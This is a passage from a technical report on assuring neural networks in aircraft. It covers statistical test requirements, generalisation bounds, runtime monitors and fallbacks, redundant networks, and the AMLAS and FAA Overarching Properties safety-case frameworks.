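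In this case the worst distribution is easy to find. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let q be the larger rate that the developers have to show. The tests help least if the whole of θ sits exactly at ε and everything else sits just above q, where a bad network is hardest to tell from a good one. After n tests without failure, the confidence that the requirement holds is then at least

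θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The table shows how many tests bring this to 95 per cent when q is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

Without any prior, the standard calculation requires 29,956 tests. A weak prior therefore does not reduce the number of tests, and a strong one decides the result before testing begins. With θ at 90 per cent, and both rates 100,000 times stricter, the developers would still need 830 million tests. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted that an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can run only 1,000 hours of tests, essentially has to believe before testing that the system will meet that target.

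The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the prior. Zhao and colleagues want to base it on the development process, and divide a network's error into three parts. The first arises when training doesn't find the best weights, and the second when the architecture can't represent the right function. Good development can reduce both, ideally to zero. The third, called the Bayes error, comes from the task itself, for example when two people label the same image differently, and no network can remove it. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but no accepted method converts a thorough data review into "90 per cent confident". A good record does not give much confidence either. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a development method and sees it succeed in all of ten projects should put its chance of succeeding in the next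 at 11 in 12.

The method also assumes that tests are independent and that the mix of conditions stays constant. Zhao and colleagues believe that dependence between successive demands matters little when failures are absent or very rare, but they call for more research. Assuming independence may be reasonable for landings on different days, but not for neighbouring video frames. The mix of conditions matters because a network that fails more often at night will have a higher overall failure rate if an airline schedules more night landings.

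### Splitting the operating envelope

Developers can use such differences by testing each part of the envelope separately. Suppose strong glare occurs on 1 per cent of landings, and the developers have proved that the network never exceeds its error limit on the rest. To show an overall failure rate of 1 in a million, they then need to show a rate of only 1 in 10,000 for landings in glare. That takes about 30,000 tests in glare instead of three million random ones. Without the proof, they would need about three million tests on the other 99 per cent alone.

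Dong and colleagues, who include Zhao, take this idea much further for networks that assign labels. They use the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in service, and proceed in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability w that an input in service falls into each cell.
3. Feed the network random inputs from each cell and measure the share λ that it gets wrong.
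4. Add up the shares, weighted by the probabilities.

For m cells, the overall failure probability is

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

In the Siemens challenge, each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The two closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the team divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. Once a cell has a label, a computer can generate any number of labelled tests in it.

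Most cells, however, contain no data and so have no known label. Dong and colleagues use the network's most common answer within such a cell as its label. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell therefore gets a perfect score there. They state this assumption as one of seven and hope that later research will relax it. A stricter assessor could count every unlabelled cell as a failure, but if those cells make up 1 per cent of the operational profile, the developers can't claim a failure rate below 1 per cent.

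The method also assumes that the dataset reflects service conditions. Dong and colleagues admit that this is often untrue because developers deliberately balance their training data. For images, there are far too many cells to examine, so the team uses another network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimates the probabilities in that compressed form, and examines only a random sample of images and the inputs close to them. It treats the errors in the other estimates as negligible. Assessors can use the method to see which assumptions a failure rate depends on, but at very low rates those assumptions matter more than the tests.

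### Simulation

Computers can run tests faster than real time, but Butler and Finelli found that this helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would take 1.32 years for a system that receives one input per day, but over a million years for one that receives ten per second.

They were thinking of one machine, but a developer today could rent 1,000 computers. If each simulated landings at 1,000 times real speed, three billion hours would take 3,000 hours, or about four months. They also warned that a tester has to determine whether each answer is right, which can take longer than running the program. A simulator removes that difficulty for the runway network because the simulation data include the aircraft's true position.

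The obstacle is now the simulator's realism. If one real landing in 10,000 involves something that the simulator cannot show, and the network fails on it, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, however many simulated landings went well. The shadow that confused TaxiNet would have been such a case if the simulator had not drawn shadows. To claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per landing, developers would have to know that fewer than one landing in a billion involves a condition that the simulator omits and the network fails on. Learning that from observation would take billions of real landings. Simulation is good for finding failures and comparing networks, but the failure rate it gives is only as credible as the evidence that the simulator matches reality.

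### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theorists approach the same question from the training data. A generalisation bound guarantees, usually at a stated confidence, that a network's error on new data from the same source exceeds its measured error by no more than a given margin. Zhao and colleagues point out that for a network that assigns labels, the error on new data, weighted by how often each input occurs, is the same as the probability of failure on demand. EASA asks applicants to propose such bounds (objective LM-04) and to verify them on the test data (LM-14).

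One standard bound holds with probability 1 − δ for every network in a set of N networks:

true error ≤ measured error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

In this formula, n is the number of independent examples, and N is the number of networks the developers might have ended up with after seeing those examples. If they froze one network before measuring its error on held-out data, N is 1. If they measured the error on the training data, N includes every network that training could have produced. A network with W weights and biases, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(32·W) possible versions.

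The runway network from the hazard analysis has 2,290 weights and biases and was trained on 179,327 images. The figures in the table assume that the images are independent, which is generous, and use a δ of 0.05. An error is an answer outside the permitted limit.

| What the developers measure | N | n | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen network on held-out data | 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
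| The best of 20 networks on held-out data | 20 | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| The runway network on its training data | 2^73,280 | 179,327 | 38 |
| VGG-16 on a million training images | about 2^(4.4 billion) | 1,000,000 | 3,900 |

The last bound is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. The developers of VGG-16 would need about 150 billion images to reduce the margin to ten points. Bounds based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a type of network can produce, have the same problem. They must hold for every network in the set, including one that has memorised the training images and fails on everything else, which a large network has the capacity to do. Training usually finds a much better network, but a bound based only on size cannot account for this.

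Held-out data avoid the problem because the network could not have memorised them, so the formula no longer includes the network's size. But for rare failures, developers should use the exact calculation from the start of this section, which is also a held-out generalisation bound. If no test fails, showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests with the exact calculation, compared with about 1.5 million with the square-root formula.

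The guarantee weakens as developers reuse the test data. If they try 20 finished networks on the same data and keep one that passes, they need 5,989 failure-free tests instead of 2,995 to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, which is a manageable increase. If they study the failures, retrain and test again on the same images, they can no longer count the networks they might have produced, so they need new data.

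### The Daedalean studies and newer results

EASA and Daedalean examined generalisation in two joint projects. Their first report, in 2020, introduced a W-shaped development process, which adds steps for managing data and training to aviation's usual sequence from requirements to verification. EASA cautioned in its announcement that the project had relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case, and that the agency still had to generalise the results.

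In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which developers choose one trained network without using the test data, then measure its performance on those data. They pass the resulting performance guarantee, together with the known failure cases, to the safety assessors. The guarantee becomes invalid if developers evaluate several networks on the test set without careful controls. It must also still hold after the network is moved to the aircraft's hardware. Because it applies only while inputs come from the distribution that the developers specified, the system must check its inputs in operation. The assessors combine the guarantee with these checks and with filters that smooth successive estimates, so the network does not have to meet the system's target failure rate on its own.

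In Daedalean's later project with the FAA, Balduzzi and colleagues derived quantitative guarantees for the landing system from the mean and variance of the network's in-sample errors. They also studied how filtering reduces errors in the estimated position. They conclude that the process can lead to performance guarantees and provides the elements for a full safety assessment, but they did not complete one.

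EASA expects generalisation to be harder to verify for unsupervised learning, in which the training data are not labelled with correct answers. For now, its guidance allows unsupervised learning only at the lower end of criticality, equivalent to DAL D.

Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a newer method from Collins Aerospace that aims for a mathematical guarantee instead of a statistical confidence level. Any such guarantee needs an assumption about the correct answers between the data points. Engineers could test on a grid, as they can for output bounds, but they would need a limit on how fast the error can change between grid points, not only on how fast the output can. They can often justify such a limit from physics when there are only a few numerical inputs, but a camera image has too many pixels for a grid.

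Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also use distances between data points. They prove bounds that depend on the geometry of the training and test data, the activation function and the size of the weights and biases. These bounds do not grow with the number of surplus parameters or with the VC dimension, which removes one cause of vacuous bounds. For one of their results, they construct ReLU networks without gradient descent, but this result requires that there be no more training examples than network inputs. The runway network takes 128 pixels as input, so the result would allow at most 128 training images and does not cover this network, which its developers trained on 179,327.

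## Monitors and fallbacks for what the network cannot guarantee

The developers of a camera-based neural network can show that its large errors are rare, but not that they are as rare as required for a catastrophic failure condition. Engineers can narrow this gap by adding simpler components that catch the network's errors or limit their effect, but those components also need safety criteria.

### Input checks, output limiters and switches

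An input check determines whether the network should process an input. It can compare measured quantities, such as speed and position, with the operating envelope. It can also reject inputs that differ too much from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The gating network that Kurd and Kelly suggested in 2003 was an early form of this check.

That idea and the guard network, which watches for unexpected behaviour, come from work Venema published at Groningen in 1999. The simplest modern counterpart of the guard network is an output limiter. If the nosewheel may turn by at most 3.4 degrees at 20 metres per second, the limiter reduces a command of 10 degrees left to 3.4 degrees left. This prevents a skid, but if the correct command was 3 degrees right, the aircraft still turns the wrong way. A limiter can also hide a fault, because the clipped output looks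 normal, so it should report how often it intervenes.

A switch goes further and hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces this design to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a complex one that performs better.

### Runtime assurance

The American standards body ASTM describes such a switch for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the method runtime assurance and surrounds the untrusted function with four components:

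- The input manager checks incoming data and rejects, for example, a compass heading of 400 degrees.
- The safety monitor watches the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- The switch passes on exactly one source of commands at a time.
- The recovery function, or fallback, keeps the aircraft safe when the monitor rejects the network.

ASTM's main example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, which treats the pilot as the untrusted function. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. It needs only data on the aircraft's motion and the terrain, so it works whether the pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

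The standard distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from a trigger threshold inside them. The distance between the two has to allow for the reaction time. On the 45-metre runway from the hazard analysis, the aircraft can move 17.5 metres sideways before a wheel reaches the edge. Suppose it points 2 degrees off the runway's direction at 60 metres per second, so it drifts at 2.1 metres per second. If the monitor and switch need 0.8 seconds, and the fallback then takes 3 seconds to bring the drift steadily to zero, the aircraft moves another

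2.1 × (0.8 + 3/2) ≈ 4.8 metres

The monitor must therefore trigger no later than 12.7 metres from the centreline. At 5 degrees off, the same reaction takes 12 metres, so the monitor must trigger by 5.5 metres. A fixed threshold would trigger too late for steep drifts or needlessly early for shallow ones. ASTM permits thresholds that change with the situation but warns that they may need an extra margin.

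The fallback must also be safe from every state in which the monitor may call it. A fallback that brakes in a straight line at 3 metres per second squared needs 600 metres to stop the aircraft from 60 metres per second. If the aircraft starts on the centreline with a heading error of 1 degree, it stops about 10 metres to the side, which is safe. At 5 degrees, it would stop 52 metres to the side, far beyond the pavement. From the centreline, this fallback works only if the heading error is below about 1.7 degrees.

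ASTM expresses the requirement as an overlap of two sets:

usable region = (states where a monitor detects misbehaviour) ∩ (states from which a fallback keeps the aircraft safe)

The designer must compute this region and ensure that the aircraft uses the system only there. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a designer who finds a gap must develop another monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation in the gap. The fallback may use only trusted data, so it cannot steer by the camera image on which the network failed.

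### How many errors the network may make

Let p be the rate at which the network makes dangerous errors, and m the share of them that the monitor misses. If the fallback always works, harm can follow only from missed errors, at a rate of p·m. With a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per use and a monitor that misses 1 dangerous error in 100, the network may therefore make dangerous errors at a rate of

10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

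This assumes that nothing blinds the monitor at the moment when the network errs. If a shared cause, such as mud on the lens, defeats both in 10 per cent of cases, the monitor misses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest:

m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The network's allowance falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, less than a tenth of what it was. The table shows the allowance for other combinations.

| Share of other errors the monitor misses | No shared cause | Shared cause in 1% of cases | Shared cause in 10% of cases |
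|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the last column, a monitor that is ten times better barely helps. Engineers gain far more by removing the shared cause, for instance by giving the monitor a different sensor. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) instead trains a monitor that takes the same inputs as the network, so a corrupted input reaches both.

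Testers also have to measure m. To show at 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 error in 100, they need to see it catch 299 dangerous errors without missing any. If the network makes one such error in 100,000 uses, collecting them would take about 30 million uses, as many as testing the whole system directly against 10⁻⁷. The monitor reduces the testing only if the developers can obtain realistic errors more easily, for example in a simulator, or can prove that the monitor works. The monitor's normal output does not supply m either. *CUBICS* (2026), a study of performance estimation, notes that monitors typically report whether a constraint holds, without quantifying the probability of failure.

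A monitor's miss rate also applies only to the network it was measured with. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated an automated car with a learning controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could make the controller safer but the car less safe. Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors in a million uses and the monitor misses one. If retraining halves the errors to 50 but the monitor can't recognise five of them, the car becomes five times as dangerous. Developers therefore have to measure the miss rate again after every retraining.

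### False alarms

If a network makes ten decisions a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good inputs raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 decisions, a crew would see about 1,000 false alarms for each real one and would soon stop trusting the alarms. To keep false alarms to one in 100 hours, the monitor could wrongly reject at most one good input in 3.6 million.

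Designers can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three would reduce them to about one every 28 hours. But glare that triggers one alarm will usually trigger the next, so the real interval would be shorter. The rule also delays a genuine alarm by at least a fifth of a second, which leaves less time to react. ASTM also warns against "chattering", where the system switches back and forth between the network and the fallback.

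Every false alarm also exposes the aircraft to the fallback's own failures. If a is the rate at which the monitor calls the fallback, and r the probability that the fallback fails when called, then

rate of harm ≈ p·m + a·r

Suppose the monitor calls the fallback on one landing in 100. To stay within a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per landing, the fallback must fail less than once in 100,000 calls, even if the monitor never misses an error.

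### How well detectors work on realistic inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors rest on the assumption that a network is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. This is often true, but an unfamiliar input need not be dangerous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should carry on under a black ceiling, but a detector may raise an alarm. A network can also misread an image that closely resembles its training data, which the detector will let through.

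*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing approach. The study tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating envelope. The second rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of disorder) or amount of edges. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training.

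We count an error when the network missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped the true one too little, or marked something other than the runway. The table shows error rates, calculated from the study's results, for the images that each monitor rejected and for those it accepted.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
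| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected correctly processed images, which made up 31 per cent of all images. An aircraft that used only the accepted images would still receive a wrong answer 17.7 per cent of the time. The check of image statistics did hardly better than discarding images at random. Dario and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, and rejecting an image outside the envelope is arguably right even when the network processes it correctly. They still conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

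On artificially degraded images, the same statistical detector rejected too many images in one test and too few in another. With mild random noise, it rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, including nearly all of those the network handled correctly. With a medium simulated frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of the images, and the detector caught only about a sixth of these errors. A high detection rate is easy to achieve if nobody limits the false alarms. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that warns about every input makes the network safe but results in bad performance.

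Results on naturally occurring changes are also modest. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares detectors on images of the Earth taken from above. Most detectors that judge one image at a time take at most a few milliseconds but are only moderately accurate. Those that examine a batch of images can be effective only after enough images have accumulated, which may be too late for an aircraft on the runway. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates ten methods for predicting how well a network will perform on changed data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. The methods work for some changes, such as artificial corruptions, but not for all the complex changes found in practice.

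Published scores can make it hard to tell whether a detector meets a safety requirement. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal input a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. But an aircraft uses the detector at one threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore also reports the delay before detection and the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95 per cent of anomalous readings. For one of its nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the better AUROC had more false alarms. Even a 95 per cent detection rate would leave the network an allowance of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the calculation above. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still consider the longest time it might need.

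### Several networks instead of one

Designers can also run several networks and compare their answers. With three position estimates, the system can use the middle one, which discards a single wild value. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends networks with different designs, training data or starting weights, because identical copies could all fail in the same way.

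How much a second network helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If two networks each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail on the same input with probability

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

The two networks in the previous section each fail once in 10,000 images and fail together once in a million, which is a correlation of only about 0.01. If the correlation were 0.1, they would fail together about once in 100,000 images. The second network would then reduce the failure rate tenfold, instead of the ten-thousandfold reduction it would give if the failures were independent.

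Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how strongly errors correlate between models trained on the same data. On small photographs of common objects, two ordinary feed-forward networks made strongly correlated errors, and so did two convolutional networks, a design specialised for images. The correlation was weak between the convolutional networks and the other models, so differences in design did help. But among several types of model trained to predict house prices, every pair had positively correlated errors. Li and colleagues deliberately did not optimise accuracy, so their results concern frequent errors. The results can't supply a value of ρ for rare, dangerous errors, but they do show that designers can't simply assume independence.

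Knight and Leveson had people write conventional programs independently from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also had substantial failures in common.

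Networks trained for one aircraft may share labels as well as photographs. If the people labelling the images mistake a painted taxiway edge for the centreline, three different networks can all learn the mistake and agree on the wrong line. A radio signal or satellite position does not depend on those labels, so it is a better check than another camera network.

### Whether a good monitor makes the network's own criteria unnecessary

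Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the strongest claim for monitors, which is that its architecture prevents any unexpected behaviour by the network from affecting safety. If that is true, developers would no longer need to show that the network is accurate, robust or free of unintended behaviour.

Collision avoidance suits this approach because a monitor can predict the distance between aircraft from their motion, so it can check a plan without information about how the network produced it. In a demonstration that Cofer presented in 2023, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generated a path around another aircraft. A separate monitor predicted the other aircraft's motion and the result of following each path, then selected one of the plans. One scenario used a deliberately defective network.

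Perception is harder to check. A monitor that recognises every wrong estimate of the centreline must be able to locate the centreline itself, and engineers gave that task to the network because they could not specify it. A detector trained on images raises the same questions about data and generalisation as the network. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) draws on interviews at five companies and finds that several underlying problems affect the specification of both data and monitors. It recommends dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor.

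A monitor can catch large errors by comparing the network's output with a less precise but independent measurement. Suppose a satellite receiver gives the runway position to within 3 metres, and the network's error must not exceed 7.2 metres. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the two positions differ by more than 4.2 metres, it will catch every network error above 7.2 metres. But for the monitor never to raise a false alarm, the network's ordinary error must stay within 1.2 metres, because the receiver may be off by 3 metres in the other direction. The developers still have to specify and test the network's accuracy. However, exceeding the 1.2-metre limit now reduces availability rather than safety, so they can let the network exceed it much more often than they could a safety limit, provided that the fallback can handle the alarms.

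A monitor can take over a safety criterion if checking an answer is easier than producing it and the check does not depend on the network's data. Otherwise, the hard specification problem moves into the monitor. Even when both conditions hold, adding a monitor takes considerable work, because Nagarajan and colleagues require the monitor, switch and fallback to meet the assurance level of the function they protect, up to DAL A. Certification authorities have also refused to lower the level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design, but tells designers not to use it as a substitute for good design of the monitored function.

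## Building the safety argument, and criticisms of the frameworks

When developers write the safety case for a taxiway network, they may already have a proof that its steering commands stay within a limit, a failure rate from tests and a miss rate for a monitor. These results depend on one another, and the safety argument has to explain how. The failure rate applies only inside the operating envelope, so the developers also need evidence that the aircraft will stay there. The proof applies only to the weights that the aircraft carries. Developers can follow one of two published frameworks, a six-stage method from the University of York or an approach built on the FAA's Overarching Properties.

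### Six stages, from the system to the installed network

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* sets out the York method, which deals mainly with networks trained offline on labelled examples. Each stage has a Goal Structuring Notation argument pattern, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
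| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers allocated to it | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The network's own requirements express the allocated ones correctly, and the network meets them | Expert reviews and simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient for developing and checking the network | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
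| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the network appropriately | Internal test results and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | The network meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development | Tests, proofs or both, and a log showing that the checks were independent |
| 6. Deployment | The complete system still meets its safety requirements | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour |

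The main argument goes from the system's requirements to the network's requirements, and then to tests or proofs. Arguments about data and learning support it by giving a reviewer reason to trust the test results, but they can't show that the network meets a requirement. A measured error rate means little until someone has justified the labels used to calculate it. AMLAS cites a study of retinal images in which one model's measured errors fell by 30 per cent when the researchers changed how they labelled the images. They first used the majority vote of three specialists, and then had the same specialists settle their disagreements.

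Developers use one set of data to develop the network and another for internal tests. A separate team collects a third set for verification, which the developers don't see. This team tries to make the network fail, so the failure rate on its deliberately difficult images will usually be higher than the rate in service. Developers who need a realistic rate have to reweight the results or also collect a random sample.

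The argument assumes that the system's engineers allocated the right requirements to the network. AMLAS states this assumption and leaves the safety case for the complete system to justify it. If the engineers set the runway network's error limit at 7.2 metres when it should have been 4, all six stages can succeed and the aircraft can still leave the pavement.

### A complete case for a pedestrian brake

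In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole method to SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for cars that runs only in a driving simulator. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its creators. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules check that the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

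The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver can do nothing to counteract it. The requirements on the recognition component follow from these hazards:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 m | 93 per cent |
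| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7 per cent |
| False detections within 80 m | At most one per 1,000 images |
| Runs of five images, taken at ten per second | In 99 per cent of runs, no pedestrian missed in more than one image |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Speed | At least ten images per second |

The 93 per cent figure comes from an example in AMLAS, which offers its examples only as clarification. Borg and colleagues used a feasibility study and system tests to check that the figure suited SMIRK, but they do not justify it with a tolerable accident rate.

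The requirement on runs of five images is the strictest. A detector that missed 7 per cent of images independently would miss at least two out of five in about 4.2 per cent of runs, but the requirement allows only 1 per cent. To meet it, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3 per cent, or to 1 per cent if the detector misses certain pedestrians in every image. The limit on false detections is looser than it looks. A car that approaches a traffic cone for four seconds records about 40 images. If errors were independent, a detector at the permitted rate would mistake the cone for a pedestrian at least once in 3.9 per cent of such approaches, and the anomaly detector would have to catch the mistake.

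The operating envelope is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The safety case is still large, because the method prescribes 34 documents and other artefacts.

The team recorded 616 scenarios with each of the simulator's eight human figures. It used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. The verification figures included the only child and the only construction worker, so neither appeared in training. This makes verification a demanding test of generalisation. But the verification images show only three figures, so however many images there are, they provide little evidence of how well the detector works across the variety of real pedestrians.

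Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led the verification. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. In one example, the overlap was only 0.3 of that area, so the detection counted as false, even though the box marked a real pedestrian and the car should have braked. The team therefore also planned tests of the complete system that measure whether the car brakes.

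The anomaly detector proved highly unreliable for close objects, so Borg and colleagues switched it off within 10 metres, a distance the car covers in about half a second at 70 km/h. Further away, once the anomaly detector rejects an object, that object stays rejected, so a single wrong rejection of a real pedestrian can prevent SMIRK from braking at all. The limit on missed pedestrians applies to the whole recognition component, including the anomaly detector, but the test plan checks it only on the pedestrian detector.

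The system tests also contain a mistake. The team describes pedestrian scenarios with six parameters, which give 2,430 combinations, and states that 25 scenarios cover every pair of values. At least 30 are needed, because the six appearances and five walking directions form 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. The published list includes 21 of the 30 and has no scenario in which the child walks straight towards the car. The team repeated every scenario with small random changes to the numbers, but this does not add the missing pairs.

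Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for SMIRK in the simulator and warn against using it in a real vehicle. They say simulation particularly limits the value of negative examples, the objects SMIRK should ignore. In training and testing, these were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, whereas a real road has dogs and rubbish bins. Because the team published the system, the data and the argument, outsiders can find such weaknesses themselves, which is seldom possible with a commercial safety case.

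### Intent, correctness and innocuity for a network

The FAA's Overarching Properties, which are intent, correctness and innocuity, do not prescribe a sequence of stages. In their study of the runway-alignment system, Paul and colleagues break these properties into premises about a network and its input filter. An applicant must support every premise with evidence.

Intent concerns whether the specified behaviour is the behaviour people want, so the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The training data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. The applicant must also show that nobody will use the network outside the scope of the desired behaviour.

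The premises for correctness concern the training process, the data for the final checks and the checks themselves. Paul and colleagues want the developers and the people who run these checks to use separate data and not share it with each other. They also want two rounds of checks, one after training and pruning and another on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

Innocuity, which means that nothing beyond the specification causes unacceptable harm, is the hardest property to show because nobody can trace unwanted behaviour to particular weights. The GE team therefore analyses the network's failures instead of its parts. Analysts list every way the component could contribute to unacceptable harm, and engineers write a requirement to mitigate each one, either on the component or on the system that receives its output. If every harmful failure is on the list and has a mitigation,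 no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

This reasoning is valid, but it depends on a complete list, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems. Their innocuity argument also needs only that suitable requirements on the receiving system exist, so someone else has to show that the system meets them.

All three properties must refer to the same context. An intent argument about taxiing in daylight and a correctness argument based on photographs taken at dusk don't together make a case for either property. Unlike the SMIRK study, which is a completed case, the GE study is a template that provides the premises of an argument but not the evidence a real applicant would need for each one.

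### One output bound in both frameworks

Suppose developers have proved that, at 20 metres per second, a network never turns the nosewheel by more than 3.4 degrees, the angle above which the aircraft may skid. Both frameworks have a place for this proof, but the questions that accompany it differ.

| Question | AMLAS | Overarching Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3.4 degrees the right limit? | Requirements stage, through reviews or simulation | Intent |
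| Does the trained network respect it? | Verification stage, through the proof | Correctness |
| Does the installed network respect it? | Deployment stage | Correctness, checked again on the target computer |
| Can a command within the limit cause harm? | Requirements stage, through a safety analysis of the outputs | Innocuity |

The last question matters because a command can respect the limit and still turn the aircraft the wrong way. Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant cannot claim innocuity without considering this failure. The York method also calls for a detailed safety analysis of the outputs, but a hurried team using it could more easily treat the limit as the whole requirement.

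AMLAS is more specific about the proof itself. It calls on developers to justify that the formula they proved expresses the safety requirement, and to show that the mathematical model in the proof behaves like the real network and rests on valid assumptions. These claims should cover rounding errors and regions that contain no valid inputs, either of which can make a proof worthless. But AMLAS gives no further guidance on how to support the claim about the mathematical model.

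Both frameworks also set conditions on the training data. These conditions add little for this criterion, because a proof about fixed weights holds no matter how the developers obtained the weights. The data matter for accuracy, where the evidence comes from tests.

### Following the steps does not make a network safe

A common objection to process frameworks is that they show what a team did instead of how its network behaves. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, report that the FAA is concerned that the draft aviation standard emphasises development processes over evaluation of the finished network. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly already preferred arguments about the product to arguments that a team had routinely carried out a set of processes. The York method is open to the same objection. Roughly four of its 34 artefacts record how the trained network or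 the complete system behaves, and most of the others are requirements, descriptions, logs and pieces of the argument.

Defenders can reply that product evidence is worthless without some evidence about the process. A perfect test score is weak evidence if the developers trained the network on the test photographs, and only records of who had access to the data can rule this out. Kurd and Kelly conceded that the two kinds of argument may be closely linked for neural networks.

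The reply justifies using process evidence to support a test result, but not to replace one. If the taxiway developers show that they checked their photographs carefully, a reviewer can place more trust in a measured error of 2 metres. Without that measurement, the reviewer has no figure to compare with the limit. A reviewer can test for this by removing all the logs from the argument and asking whether direct evidence remains for each criterion.

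### Who decides what is sufficient

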